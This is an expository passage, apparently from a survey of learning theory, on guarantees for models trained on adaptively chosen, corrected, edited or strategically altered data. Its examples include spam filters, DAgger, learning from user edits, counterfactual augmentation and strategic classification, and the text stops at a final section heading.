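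Exploration costs money because some of the extra borrowers will default, and Yang and colleagues show that it must reach a minimum level before it tightens their bound. A bank can limit its losses by exploring only just below the threshold, but it then learns nothing new about people with much lower scores. Reweighting old decisions has a similar weakness. *Active Learning with Logged Data* (2018) notes that reweighting uses data inefficiently if the old policy rarely sampled an important part of the population, and proposes requesting a few extra labels where they are most needed. Theorists use the term "coverage" for the degree to which training data include the kinds of cases the finished model will be used on, and coverage matters just as much for data on human preferences.

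### When each model shapes the next sample

Importance weighting requires a record of the selection probabilities, which many training loops lack. In self-training, for example, a model labels new messages itself, adds those it is most confident about to its training data, and trains again. Rodemann and Bailie (2025), in *Generalization Bounds and Stopping Rules for Learning with Adaptively Selected Data*, work out how far any loop of this kind can drift from the population it started with. They assume the initial sample is random but make no assumptions about later examples, whose labels may even be wrong.

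Their measure of drift is the Wasserstein distance, which in its simplest form is the smallest average distance that examples have to move to turn one dataset into another. Suppose the first round changes m of the n examples. No example can move further than D, the greatest possible distance between two examples, so the sample moves by at most (m/n) × D. The crucial assumption is about later rounds. If two samples are some distance apart, the samples that the loop makes from them must be at most L times that distance apart. The second round can then move the sample at most L times as far as the first did, the third at most L² times as far, and so on. After T rounds the total drift is at most

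(1 + L + L² + … + L^(T−1)) × (m/n) × D.

If L is below 1, the loop is a contraction, meaning that each round turns a change in the sample into a smaller one, and the sum in brackets never exceeds 1/(1 − L). If 10 of 1,000 examples are changed in the first round and L = 0.5, the sample can drift by at most 2% of D. With the same initial change and L = 1, the limit on drift grows by 1% of D per round. With L = 1.2, the limit exceeds D in round 17 and becomes vacuous, because no two datasets can be further apart than D.

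For a loop that is a contraction and converges, Rodemann and Bailie bound the final model's risk by its training error plus two terms. One is proportional to the drift limit. The other accounts for chance in the initial sample and can shrink very slowly as the sample grows: if features and label together have ten dimensions, halving it takes about 1,000 times as many examples. They present their bounds as a baseline for cases where nobody can vouch for the new data. More specialised results are tighter when their assumptions hold.

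Contraction doesn't always keep the drift limit small. For a yes-or-no classifier that gains one example per round, the known sufficient conditions give L = (n − 1)/n, where n is the size of the initial sample. The drift limit after T rounds is then (1 − L^T) × D, which approaches D as the number of rounds grows. With an initial sample of 1,000, however, it is still only about 2% of D after 20 rounds. Rodemann and Bailie therefore also give bounds that hold after any number of rounds, which lead to a stopping rule. The company sets the largest error it can accept, calculates the bound after each round, and stops the loop before the bound exceeds that level.

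The assumption about L rules out some common methods. If a program always selects the message nearest its boundary, a tiny shift in the boundary can make it select a very different message, and no value of L is large enough to allow for that change. A rule whose selections change gradually as the model changes can satisfy the assumption.

### When a person picks the examples

Somebody who already knows the right filter can teach it with very few examples. A cut-off takes two: a legitimate message just below it and a spam message just above it. Any program that fits both must put its cut-off between them. A teaching set is a set of examples that singles out one filter from its class. To teach a word filter that uses 5 of the 20 suspicious words, the staff need six messages: one legitimate message containing all 15 harmless words, and five spam messages that each contain exactly one of the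 other five. Learning the filter from random mail took 338 messages. A teacher has an advantage even over an active learner. *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries* (2026) points out that a teacher can use a different set for each target, whereas a learner needs one questioning strategy that works for all targets.

The classical bound doesn't take into account how well the teacher chose the examples. For two examples and a VC dimension of 1, it limits the gap between risk and empirical risk to 136%, which is vacuous, because it must also hold for two random messages, which would teach the program almost nothing. But the company can get a guarantee by using unlabelled messages. If a perfect cut-off exists and both labels are correct, the filter can make mistakes only on messages that score between the two examples. The company can estimate the share of such messages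 from a fresh random sample. If none of 3,000 messages scores in that range, the filter's error is below 0.1% with 95% confidence.

An attacker can also use correctly labelled examples, which is called a clean-label attack. Checking the labels won't expose it. Suppose a perfect filter is on the list and the program returns any filter that fits all its examples. With 338 random messages, there is a 95% chance that every word filter fitting them has an error of at most 5%. Extra examples with correct labels can only shrink the set of filters that fit, so this guarantee holds however many the attacker adds.

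The attacker can still influence which messages the filter gets wrong, and a fraudster may care about only one message. A message is open to attack only if two of the surviving filters disagree about it, so at most θ × 5% of the mail is open to attack. That limit is 10% for cut-offs, but it can be all of the mail for a class with a large θ, even though no single attack pushes the filter's overall error above 5%.

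With some learning rules, the attacker can't do harm by adding correctly labelled examples. Suppose the program starts with all twenty suspicious words and deletes every word that appears in a legitimate message. It never deletes a word that belongs in the right filter, so it may flag too much mail but never lets spam through. An extra message with a correct label can only remove another harmless word, which improves the filter.

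For other classes, no learning rule gives full protection. Blum, Hanneke, Qian and Shao proved this in 2021 for linear classifiers when examples may lie arbitrarily close to the boundary. If a clear margin separates positive from negative examples, protection is possible, but the number of examples needed grows exponentially with the number of features. If the attacker can add at most t examples, a learner can protect any class of finite VC dimension with a random sample whose size grows roughly in proportion to t.

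When no filter on the list is perfect, correctly labelled examples can also raise the overall error. Among 1,000 random messages from the four groups, the best cut-off makes about 25 mistakes and the one through the middle of group 3 makes about 50. If an attacker adds 26 legitimate messages from the lower half of group 3, the best cut-off gets them all wrong, which brings it to 51 mistakes. The other gets them all right and stays at about 50, so the program switches to it, and the program's error on real mail doubles from 2.5% to 5%.

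An attacker who supplies a share q of the examples can raise the excess risk over the best filter on the list by at most q/(1 − q), apart from the usual sampling error. In this example, the limit is 26/1,000, or 2.6 percentage points, and the attack added 2.5. The same limit applies to wrong labels, and it matches the threshold Kearns and Li found for malicious errors. A company can therefore partly protect itself by capping the share of training data that any outsider supplies.

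If a perfect filter does exist, abstaining gives much stronger protection. The program sorts a message only if all the surviving filters agree on it, and sends the rest to the staff. The perfect filter is always among the surviving ones, so every automatic decision is correct, and an attacker's correctly labelled examples can only reduce the number of messages the staff have to read. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* extends this approach to noisy labels, but only for cut-offs.

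## Do the bounds hold when people correct the model while it learns?

People often correct a model's output instead of labelling examples from scratch. The classical bounds don't cover such corrections, and the theorems that do require stronger assumptions about the people or the task.

Suppose a spam filter shows a member of staff four random messages at a time, each with a proposed label. The staff member either accepts all four labels with one click, if they are right, or corrects one wrong label and leaves any others alone. *Learning from partial correction* (Dasgupta and Luby, 2017) studies this way of learning. The program answers a random question with c parts (c = 4 for the spam filter), and an expert either accepts the whole answer or fixes one wrong part. In the paper's own example, a biologist checks a proposed family tree of six random species. The biologist might point out that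 dolphins and whales belong together, apart from zebras, without redrawing the tree.

The four messages are a random sample of the mail, but the corrected message is not, because it depends on the current filter, and therefore on all earlier corrections, and on which mistakes the staff member prefers to fix. Two people could see the same mail and produce quite different training sets.

### Fixing the largest or the smallest mistake

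Which mistake an expert corrects can matter a lot, even when the program is only learning a cut-off. Suppose suspicion scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and all mail is spam, so the right cut-off is 0. The program starts with a cut-off of 1, which lets everything through, and after each correction it lowers the cut-off to the score of the corrected message. One expert always corrects the highest-scoring mistake, because it is the most glaring, while another always corrects the lowest-scoring one.

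In the first round, all four labels are wrong. The highest of four random scores is 0.8 on average and the lowest is 0.2, so the first expert brings the cut-off down to about 0.8 and the second to about 0.2. Labelling one message at random would have brought it to 0.5 on average, so fixing the most glaring mistake teaches the program less.

This disadvantage shrinks as the filter improves. Once the cut-off reaches 0.1, about 95% of the sets contain at most one mistake, so both experts usually make the same correction. With the first expert, an average round then lowers the cut-off 3.3 times as much as one random label would. With the second, it lowers it 3.6 times as much. Both figures approach 4 as the cut-off approaches 0, because the expert has in effect checked four messages.

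The first expert's habit does more harm when the program repeats the same messages. In another of Dasgupta and Luby's examples, the program shows the same c evenly spaced messages every round. The expert works down from the top, correcting one message per round, and takes about c/2 rounds to halve the error. With 100 messages, this takes about 50 rounds, whereas labelling a single message chosen at random would halve the error on average.

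### A guarantee for any choice of corrections

Dasgupta and Luby prove that no choice of corrections can hold the program back for ever. Suppose one of M models is perfect and the program always proposes a model that fits all the feedback so far. Then, with probability 1 − δ, it will propose a model with an error of at most ε within

2c × (2 ln(M/δ)/ε + 1)

rounds, even if the expert picks corrections to slow it down. Error here is the chance that a random question has at least one wrong part. For four-message questions, the 2^20 word filters, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 2,705 rounds. If the staff labelled all four messages every time, 169 questions would be enough. Of this sixteenfold difference, a factor of four comes from c, and the rest comes from the method of proof. The difference in work is smaller, because 169 full answers take 676 labels, while many of the 2,705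 rounds may need only a click.

The proof relies on a bad filter being eliminated as soon as the expert corrects a label that the filter gets wrong. For each bad filter, the proof adds up the probability of this happening in each round. Once the total reaches ln(M/δ), the probability that the filter remains is at most δ/M. When every bad filter has reached this total, the union bound over the M filters shows that the probability of any bad filter remaining is at most δ.

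An expert who keeps correcting the same kind of mistake can't preserve bad filters for long. After enough corrections of one kind, all the remaining filters get nearly all such messages right, so the next correction has to be of a different kind. An accepted answer confirms every part at once, so the proof can count it towards the parts with the least coverage so far. By halfway through the allotted rounds, the feedback has covered nearly everything. Every later round with a bad filter would cover some of what is left, and too little is left for that to happen in all of them.

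The factor of c is almost unavoidable. Dasgupta and Luby construct a case where some questions are rare and the right answer to every part is "no". Each rival model wrongly answers "yes" to at most one part of each rare question. A correction rules out "yes" for only one part, so the program's next model may be wrong on another part. With bad luck, the program may have to see the same rare question c times. This takes on the order of c·ln M/(ε·ln c) rounds, which matches the theorem's bound except for the factor of ln c.

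The theorem guarantees that a good filter will appear, but not that the company will recognise it. The program can identify a good filter by keeping each one for 338 rounds, long enough to estimate its error from how often the expert accepts its answers. With at most 16 filters, this raises the maximum to about 5,400 rounds.

These bounds require random questions, truthful feedback and a perfect model on the list. Truthful feedback is probably the hardest to get, because accepting an answer counts as confirming all four labels. A hurried employee who clicks "accept" without noticing a wrong label can eliminate the perfect model.

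### Corrections that are sometimes wrong

Partial correction is related to equivalence queries, an older setting that Dana Angluin introduced in 1988. The learner shows a teacher its whole model, and the teacher either accepts it or points to an input that the model gets wrong. Nothing is random here, so the theorems bound the number of corrections instead of the error on new data.

A simple strategy is to propose, for each message, the label that wins a majority vote of the surviving filters. Each time the teacher corrects a label, the program discards the filters that voted for it, which are at least half of those remaining. If the program starts with 2^20 filters, the teacher makes at most 20 corrections.

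The same strategy lowers the count for four-message questions. The program changes its proposal only after a correction, so it makes at most 21 proposals. With 95% probability, no proposal with an error above 10% goes 61 random questions in a row without a correction. Some proposal must reach 61 within 21 × 61 = 1,281 rounds. This is less than half of 2,705 and doesn't depend on c. The lower bound still holds because it applies to a program that proposes unlucky models from its list, and a majority vote need not match any single model. But counting the votes of all surviving models is impractical when there are too many to list.

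Emamjomeh-Zadeh and Kempe (2017), in *A General Framework for Robust Interactive Learning*, allow for false feedback. In each round the feedback is right with probability p, which must be above one half. Otherwise it can be anything, including deliberately misleading. Their program gives every model a weight. After each round it multiplies the weight by p if the model fits the feedback and by 1 − p if it doesn't, so a false correction makes the right model look less likely without eliminating it. The main term in the expected number of rounds is

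log₂ M / (1 − H(p)),

where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) measures how unpredictable the feedback's correctness is. For 2^20 models, this is 38 rounds at p = 0.9, 72 at p = 0.8 and 689 at p = 0.6. Smaller terms come on top.

The method also works for rankings and clusterings if one can connect all possible models in a network where every correct suggestion lies on a shortest path from the proposed model to the right one. For a ranking of search results, such a network exists if users may swap only neighbouring results, but Emamjomeh-Zadeh and Kempe show that none exists if users may swap any two.

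The guarantee also requires that the user have an independent chance of giving correct feedback in every round. Towards the end, the program shows the user the same few models repeatedly and checks how often the user confirms each one. This averages out occasional slips of attention, but it can't correct for a fixed belief, such as that all invoices are spam, because the user repeats the same error each time.

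### When one mistake leads to the next

A program that steers a car makes a series of decisions, each of which affects its next input. The simplest way to train it is behaviour cloning, which means recording an expert driver and training a model to predict the expert's action in each situation. But the recordings contain only situations the expert got into.

Suppose the model chooses wrongly in a fraction ε = 0.1% of those situations and a drive has T = 100 steps. If the steps were separate decisions, it would make an average of 0.1 mistakes per drive. But one mistake can take the car to the edge of the road, where the expert never was, and the model may then get every remaining step wrong. If it does, a first mistake leads to about 50 wrong steps on average, which raises the average to about 5 mistakes per drive. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online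 Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives a general limit of T²ε, which is 10 here, and notes that growth with the square of T is unavoidable in some cases.

Their remedy is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

1. Train a model on recordings of the expert.
2. Let the model drive, and have the expert give the right action for every situation it gets into.
3. Add these answers to all the earlier data and train again.
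4. Repeat for N rounds, and keep the version that does best in validation.

If N is roughly u × T or more, the total cost of the best version exceeds the expert's by at most

u × T × ε_N + a constant.

Here ε_N is the error of the best single model on the situations from all N rounds, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can always recover within a few steps, u is small and the limit grows only in proportion to T. On a cliff road, where one slip can end the drive, u may be as large as T, and the limit is no better than the one for plain copying.

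The proof requires a no-regret learner, not independent examples. Such a learner's average loss over the rounds approaches that of the best fixed model in hindsight, even if an opponent picks each round's data. In DAgger, each round's data come from the current model's driving, so the average loss measures how well the models perform in situations that their driving creates. At least one model must do at least as well as the average. Training on all the data so far is a no-regret method if the loss is strongly convex.

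The guarantee is weak when ε_N is large. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) lists an achievable loss in the visited situations among its assumptions. If no model in the class can handle both normal driving and recovery, ε_N stays high, and so does the bound.

The theorem also requires a lot of data. With T = 100, the simplest analysis by Ross and colleagues guarantees a sampling error below 1/T with 95% confidence only after about 60,000 drives. Their experiments needed far fewer. In the racing game Super Tux Kart, with a human expert and one lap per round, after 15 rounds the kart never fell off the track. Plain copying didn't improve with more laps, because the expert's laps were all similar and included no examples of recovering from a mistake.

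*Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026) notes that human experts struggle to give good corrections in DAgger because constant switching between the model's actions and the expert's makes the system oscillate. In a variant called HG-DAgger, the expert takes over when the situation looks unsafe and hands back control afterwards. The data then depend on when the expert steps in. According to *Physical AI*, adding corrections helps only if they are accurate and cover the relevant failures.

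### When plain copying is enough

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) prove in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that errors need not compound if the model can match the expert exactly. They analyse whole sequences of actions instead of single steps.

The simplest version follows from the proof for word filters. Suppose the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, and one of M models matches the expert everywhere. Take any model that fits all n recorded drives, and treat each drive as one example. With probability 1 − δ, the chance that this model departs from the expert at any point in a new drive is at most ln(M/δ)/n. Until the first departure, the model and the expert have been in the same situations, so this chance is the same whichever of them is driving. If two drives can differ in total cost by at most R, the model's expected extra cost is at most

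R × ln(M/δ) / n.

With 2^20 models and 338 recorded drives, that is 5% of R. If each step can carry a penalty of up to one point, R equals T, and the limit grows in proportion to T instead of T².

Foster and colleagues prove a similar bound for models that choose actions at random, when training uses the log loss, the usual loss for language models. They also show that no method, with or without corrections, can do substantially better in every case from the same number of drives.

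Three conditions have to hold. First, the expert must always act the same way in the same situation. Otherwise the bound can shrink as slowly as 1/√n, and the number of drives needed can again grow with T². Second, the same model must handle every step. If each step has its own model, ln M grows in proportion to T and the quadratic penalty returns, though DAgger can still avoid it. Third, the class must contain the right model. The kart's steering was a linear function of a 25-by-19-pixel image, which probably couldn't match a human driver exactly, and this may be why copying failed there.

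The comparison also changes if the company pays for each labelled situation instead of each drive. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, analyse a version of DAgger that asks the expert about one random situation per drive. This version has a better guarantee than copying if an interactive label costs well under R/u times as much as a recorded one, where R/u is 20 if a drive can lose 100 points and a single slip at most 5. In tests on four simulated robots, their method matched or beat copying on several tasks with half as many labels. However, the experts in these tests were trained networks, and a person may find it harder to judge a single situation out of context.

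### Explanations and comments

Corrections can also include reasons. In *Discriminative Feature Feedback with General Teacher Classes* (Bar Oz, Lechner and Sabato, 2025), the program justifies each prediction by pointing to an earlier example. It might label a picture "zebra" because the picture resembles an earlier one of a zebra. If the label is wrong, the teacher gives the right one and names a feature that separates the two pictures, such as the missing stripes.

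Explanations can greatly reduce the number of mistakes a program makes. Suppose a message is spam exactly when it contains one particular word, and the vocabulary is unlimited. If the staff only label messages, an opponent who picks the messages can make the program err every time. When the staff also explain their corrections, the program can let everything through, citing an empty message as its reason, until its first mistake. The staff then name the word that makes that message spam, and the program makes no further mistakes.

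Bar Oz and colleagues define a dimension d, the lowest limit on mistakes that any deterministic program can guarantee, whatever the order of the messages. The guarantee assumes that the teacher's labels and explanations both follow one of a known set of patterns. If the teacher breaks the pattern in k rounds, a simple method makes at most (k + 1)d + k mistakes, and for some sets of teachers no method can guarantee fewer than (k + 1)d − k − 2. With d = 5 and k = 10, these limits are 65 and 43, so each faulty round can cause several further mistakes. When the teacher gives only labels, and d is the corresponding dimension, the best guarantee is k plus a term of order √(kd) + d, so when there are many faulty labels, each adds only about one mistake. Explanations speed up learning, but some programs that rely on them make many more mistakes when the teacher is faulty.

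Comments in ordinary language can be even more informative. *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2026) studies a program that tries something, receives a comment and never sees a score. The paper measures how hard it is to learn from different kinds of comment. In one example, the solution to a problem has L steps, with S options for each. The last column applies the paper's formulas, without constants, to six steps with ten options each.

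| What the comment reveals | Order of difficulty | Six steps, ten options |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the whole solution is right | S^L | 1,000,000 |
| Where the first mistake is | S × L | 60 |
| How to correct the first mistake | L | 6 |
| The full solution | 1 | 1 |

Their algorithm, HELiX, keeps a set of hypotheses about the task and drops those that the comments contradict. Its average shortfall from the best possible score shrinks at least as fast as T^(−1/4) over T rounds, up to logarithmic factors, so halving this bound can take 16 times as many rounds. The guarantee depends on a verifier that can judge how well a hypothesis fits a comment. Comments may be noisy, but on average the true hypothesis must fit them at least as well as any other. In experiments on the games Battleship and Minesweeper, a language model acted as the verifier. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that some language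 models may not do this well.

A teacher who doesn't know the right answer can still describe what the program did. If a robot goes to the bedroom when asked to go to the kitchen, the teacher gives the instruction that matches the route it took. *Provable Interactive Learning with Hindsight Instruction Feedback* (Misra, Pacchiano and Schapire, 2024) proves that in general the total shortfall over T rounds must grow at least as fast as √(KT), where K is the number of possible responses. For a robot that can take millions of routes, any guarantee subject to this limit is too weak to be useful. The paper removes K from the bound by assuming that the teacher's descriptions depend on a small number of features of each response, and that the program can already compute those features.

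### Learning from users' edits

Users of writing assistants correct drafts for their own purposes, so the company gets their edits for free. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways of learning from these edits. The company can train the model to reproduce the edited text, treat each edit as a sign that the user prefers the new version to the old one, or train the model to minimise the amount of editing.

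The first two guarantees rest on an assumption about how people edit. For any two drafts A and B, the chance that a user changes A into B, divided by the chance of the reverse change, must equal the chance that an ideal model would write B, divided by the chance that it would write A. Users who rarely edit can still satisfy this, because laziness reduces the chance of both changes by the same factor. But if users find it easier to delete a paragraph than to write one, they will shorten drafts more often than the ideal model would justify, and the model will learn to write too little.

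Training on the edited text also requires users to edit thoroughly. If they turn any draft into the ideal one at least 30% of the time, the edited texts are at least 30% closer to the ideal than the drafts. The other 70% of the gap may remain, however many edits the company collects. Treating edits as preferences avoids this limit, but the drafts and edits must cover enough of the possible outputs for training to distinguish good models from bad ones. Minimising the amount of editing needs no assumption about the ratio of changes. It works best when some of the drafts are already good and a simple formula can predict how much users will edit.

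Misra and colleagues tested the first two methods with a language model in place of the users. A strong user edited each draft to meet all of a hidden list of preferences, and a weak user edited it to meet only some of them at a time. The score is how much a strong user later had to edit, relative to the length of the draft. On summaries, the untrained model scored about 0.95. Training on the edited text lowered this to 0.54 with a strong user's edits but only to 0.93 with a weak user's, as the theory predicts. Treating edits as preferences gave 0.83 with the weak user but 1.08 with the strong one. The theory doesn't explain the strong user's result, which is worse than no training. Combining the two methods during training gave 0.21 with the strong user and 0.36 with the weak one. On emails, however, the combination did slightly worse than preferences alone with the strong user's edits and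 much worse with the weak user's.

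## What happens when people rewrite the inputs or change their behaviour?

A model's training data can differ from the data it is later used on, even when every label is correct. People cause this difference when they rewrite training examples to make them more instructive, and when they change their behaviour because a model is used to judge them. Some guarantees still hold after these changes, but they require knowing how much the data have changed or how people will respond.

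### From one department's mail to another's

Suppose the company trains a filter on the sales department's mail and then uses it in the legal department. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved that for every filter in the class,

error on legal mail ≤ error on sales mail + distance + λ.

The distance depends on what the filters in the class can detect. Any two filters may disagree more often on one kind of mail than on the other, and the distance is the largest difference between their disagreement rates on sales mail and legal mail, over all pairs of filters. Two cut-offs disagree only on messages that score between them, so for cut-offs the distance is the largest difference in the share of mail in any band of scores. If 10% of sales mail and 25% of legal mail score between 40 and 60, and no other band differs by more, the distance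 is 0.15. Differences that don't affect the scores, such as letterheads, don't affect the distance.

The last term, λ, is the lowest total error that any single filter in the class can achieve on the two kinds of mail. If that filter misclassifies 1% of sales mail and 2% of legal mail, λ is 0.03. A filter that misclassifies 3% of sales mail then misclassifies at most 3% + 15% + 3% = 21% of legal mail.

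The proof compares the trained filter with the best joint one. Wherever the two disagree, one of them is wrong, so they disagree on at most 3 + 1 = 4% of sales mail. By the definition of the distance, they disagree on at most 4 + 15 = 19% of legal mail. The joint filter is wrong on 2% of legal mail, so the trained filter is wrong on at most 21%.

The company can measure the error on sales mail from its labels. It can use unlabelled mail to estimate the distance between sales and legal mail, by training a second classifier to guess which department each message came from. In the example, the best rule classifies messages scoring between 40 and 60 as legal mail and all others as sales mail. This is wrong for 10% of sales mail and 75% of legal mail, and subtracting both error rates from one gives a distance of 0.15. With 10,000 unlabelled messages from each department, the theorem adds 19 percentage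 points for sampling error at 95% confidence, although the DKW inequality would reduce this to 6 for cut-offs.

The company can't estimate λ without labelled legal mail, and with enough of that it could train on legal mail directly. Ignoring λ is risky when the departments disagree about what counts as spam. If invoices make up 10% of the mail in both departments, and only the legal department wants them, every filter misclassifies invoices in at least one department, so λ is at least 0.10 even if the two departments' unlabelled mail looks identical.

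Ben-David and colleagues tested these ideas with classifiers that judged whether Amazon reviews were positive. They trained the classifiers on reviews of other products and tested them on reviews of clothing. For books and DVDs, the distance alone was well above one half, so the bound allowed more errors than random guessing would make. The bound was still useful for comparing sources, because training on more distant products led to higher errors.

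They also studied how to use a few labels from the setting where the model will be used. Training can minimise a weighted average of the errors on the old and new data, and their bound can guide the choice of weights. For a class of VC dimension 1,601 and a combined distance and λ of 0.715, the best weighting according to the bound ignores the old data altogether once there are about 3,130 new labels, even with unlimited sales mail.

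### Edits meant to help

People sometimes change the training distribution on purpose. In 2020, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton asked crowd workers to make the smallest edits that would change each text's correct label. A worker might make a positive film review negative by replacing "excellent" with "terrible". The result is called counterfactually augmented data.

The edits are supposed to remove misleading clues. If most reviews that mention a sequel are negative, a classifier may learn to treat the word "sequel" as a sign of a negative review. Suppose editors then reverse the sentiment of every review but leave that word in place. In the originals and the edited versions together, "sequel" occurs equally often in positive and negative reviews, so it no longer predicts the label.

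Ben-David and colleagues' bound can't show whether editing the training texts will work. Its distance and λ terms are the same for every model in the class, whereas edits are meant to change which model training selects. Edits can also increase the distance, because edited texts may differ from the texts that people write naturally.

Kaushik and colleagues also edited examples from SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. The task is to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Models often take shortcuts, such as treating words like "no" and "never" as signs of a contradiction. In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020), Huang, Liu and Bowman trained RoBERTa, a language model, on three datasets: 1,700 original pairs, those pairs plus their edits (8,300 in total), and 8,300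 unedited pairs. They tested the models on MNLI, which has the same task but draws on more varied texts.

Adding edits to the 1,700 originals helped, but training on 8,300 ordinary pairs worked just as well. On test sentences with an irrelevant negation added, the model trained with edits did worse than the other two models. Writing a new example takes about as long as editing an old one, so Huang and colleagues saw no obvious value in paying for edits as training data.

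Part of the explanation may be that an edit contains less new information than a new example. The edited set had 42,500 distinct four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in the ordinary set. Its effective sample size under the classical bounds would also be smaller than its 8,300 pairs, because each edit depends on its original and the pairs form only about 1,700 independent groups.

### Clues that nobody edits

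Edits can also teach a model to ignore useful clues. Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, give the example of a lady standing next to her two children, who are eating a pizza. An editor changes "eating" to "drinking" in the sentence "The two children near the lady are eating something", which turns a true statement into a contradiction. Both versions mention two children, so a model trained on this pair learns that only the verb matters. It may then wrongly accept a sentence about three children.

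The mathematical version uses a linear model fitted by least squares. Useful features have the same relation to the label everywhere, while misleading features have a relation to the label that changes when the model is used. If editors shift every useful feature to the value typical of the opposite label, the misleading features get a weight of zero and the model is ideal. But any useful feature that editors leave unchanged also gets a weight of zero, because it now occurs equally often with both labels.

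Joshi and He prove that a model trained on such incomplete edits can be worse than one trained without any. For example, suppose the useful and misleading features are equally informative in the original data, and editors change features that carry a quarter of the useful signal. If the misleading features are unrelated to the label when the model is used, the average squared difference from the ideal model's predictions is 0.30 with the edits and 0.17 without.

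Their experiments on SNLI show the same problem. They trained RoBERTa on 1,400 examples at a time, using either ordinary pairs or originals with only one kind of edit.

| Training data | Accuracy on inserted words | Accuracy on replaced words | Accuracy on negations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 74.9% | 75.2% | 69.3% |
| Edits that insert words | 79.3% | 67.8% | 55.0% |
| Edits that replace words | 68.6% | 79.7% | 66.0% |

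Training on one kind of edit improved accuracy on that kind of change and reduced it on the others shown here. The pattern was weaker on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, where training on replaced words also helped with several other changes. Using more kinds of edit in a training set of the same size improved accuracy on MNLI. But when Joshi and He added more of the crowd's edits, the benefit levelled off, probably because the workers kept making similar ones. With more than about 2,000 examples, ordinary SNLI pairs gave better results than the edited ones.

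Better training can recover some of the lost clues. *PairCFR* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) added a second training objective that pushes examples with different labels apart in the model's internal representation. An original and its edit differ only in the edited words, but the model must also separate the original from unrelated examples, which makes it more likely to use the rest of the text. The method beat the alternatives on three of four outside test sets for each of two tasks. Some other methods trained on edited data still did worse than methods trained without it.

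These experiments used models that are very small by the standards of 2026, and stronger models may benefit less from the edits. Joshi and He saw a hint of this on MNLI, where edits raised BERT's accuracy from 59.7% to 60.2% but lowered that of RoBERTa, whose initial training used more text, from 73.8% to 70.0%.

Language models can now write the edits, with mixed results. In *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026), adding machine-written edits to the training data generally made classifiers of short texts in many languages more robust to edits written by people. On XNLI, a multilingual version of the sentence-pair task, the added edits made classifiers less robust in English, but combining edits in several languages helped in Arabic, Hindi and Swahili.

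### Examples written to fool a model

Workers can also write examples aimed at a model's weaknesses. Nie and colleagues built the Adversarial NLI dataset this way in 2020, with people and a model working in a loop. Huang and colleagues point out that the data are adversarial to the particular model in the loop.

Such a collection is misleading on its own. Suppose a filter misfiles 5% of the mail and the staff collect only messages it gets wrong. The filter's error on the collection is 100%. A second filter that always gives the opposite answer has an error of 0% on the collection and 95% on real mail. A company that trained only on the collection could end up with the second filter.

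Mixing in ordinary mail prevents this. If the staff had drawn the mistakes at random from real mail, the company could give them a total weight of 5% and correctly sorted messages a total weight of 95%. The weighted error would then be an unbiased estimate of the risk, as in importance-weighted active learning. But nobody can work out the right weights for invented messages, because nobody knows how often similar messages occur in real mail.

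### Applicants who change their scores

Editors want the model to succeed, but the people it judges may want only a favourable decision. Strategic classification is the problem of learning a rule that stays accurate when people adapt to it.

Suppose a bank's applicants repay if their unaltered credit score is at least 600 and default otherwise. If the bank lends to everyone with a score of at least 600, it makes no mistakes as long as nobody alters their score. But suppose every applicant can raise their score by up to 20 points, for instance by moving debts around for a month, without becoming any more likely to repay. If 10% of applicants start between 580 and 600, they can all reach the cut-off, and the bank will wrongly lend to them.

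Raising the cut-off to 620 solves the problem. Everyone with a true score of 600 or more can reach it, and nobody else can. If the bank has unaltered past data and knows how far applicants can raise their scores, it can find this cut-off by counting the mistakes each possible cut-off would produce after everyone had done so. The learning problem is no harder than before, because each cut-off has the same effect as one 20 points lower on unaltered scores.

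For other classes, the moves can make learning harder. Sundaram, Vullikanti and colleagues (2020), in *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification*, measure this with the strategic VC dimension. It works like the ordinary VC dimension, but it counts the decisions people receive after each has made their best move, weighing the benefit of the decision they prefer against the cost of moving. If this dimension is d, then on the order of

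(d + ln(1/δ)) / ε²

examples are enough to get within ε of the best rule in the class. The training data must be unaltered, the moves must not change the true labels, and the learner must know what each move costs. People may want different decisions. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, some people wanted to qualify for a test and others, afraid of losing income, did not.

For linear classifiers with k features, the strategic VC dimension is at most k + 1, no higher than the ordinary VC dimension, if a given change costs everybody the same. If costs differ from person to person, the strategic VC dimension can be infinite with only two features, and then no amount of data guarantees a good rule for every distribution.

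Filmus, Moran and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic PAC Learnability via Geometric Definability*, show that learning can become impossible even if everybody can move the same distance along a line. A small version of their construction has four rules, each of which accepts only certain exact scores:

| Accepted scores | Applicant at 1⅓ | Applicant at 2⅓ |
|---|---|---|
| None | Rejected | Rejected |
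| 1.1 | Accepted | Rejected |
| 2.01 | Rejected | Accepted |
| 1.11 and 2.11 | Accepted | Accepted |

Shattering two scores would require one rule that accepts both and another that accepts only the first, but no two rules accept the same score, so the VC dimension is 1. If applicants can move by up to ⅓, however, the two applicants in the table can receive all four combinations of decisions, and the strategic VC dimension is 2. The same pattern works for any number of applicants. A more elaborate class with a VC dimension of 1 has an infinite strategic VC dimension for every distance that people might move.

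Rules like these are unlikely in practice. Filmus and colleagues also prove that a class stays learnable if fixed formulas with a limited number of adjustable parameters describe both its rules and the possible moves. The formulas may use arithmetic, comparisons, exponentials and logarithms, which covers linear classifiers, decision trees and many neural networks. Limiting people's options can also keep a class learnable. According to *Learnability Gaps of Strategic Classification* (2024), if each person has at most k possible moves and the learner knows them, the number of examples needed grows only by a factor of about log k.

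### Retraining on data that the model has changed

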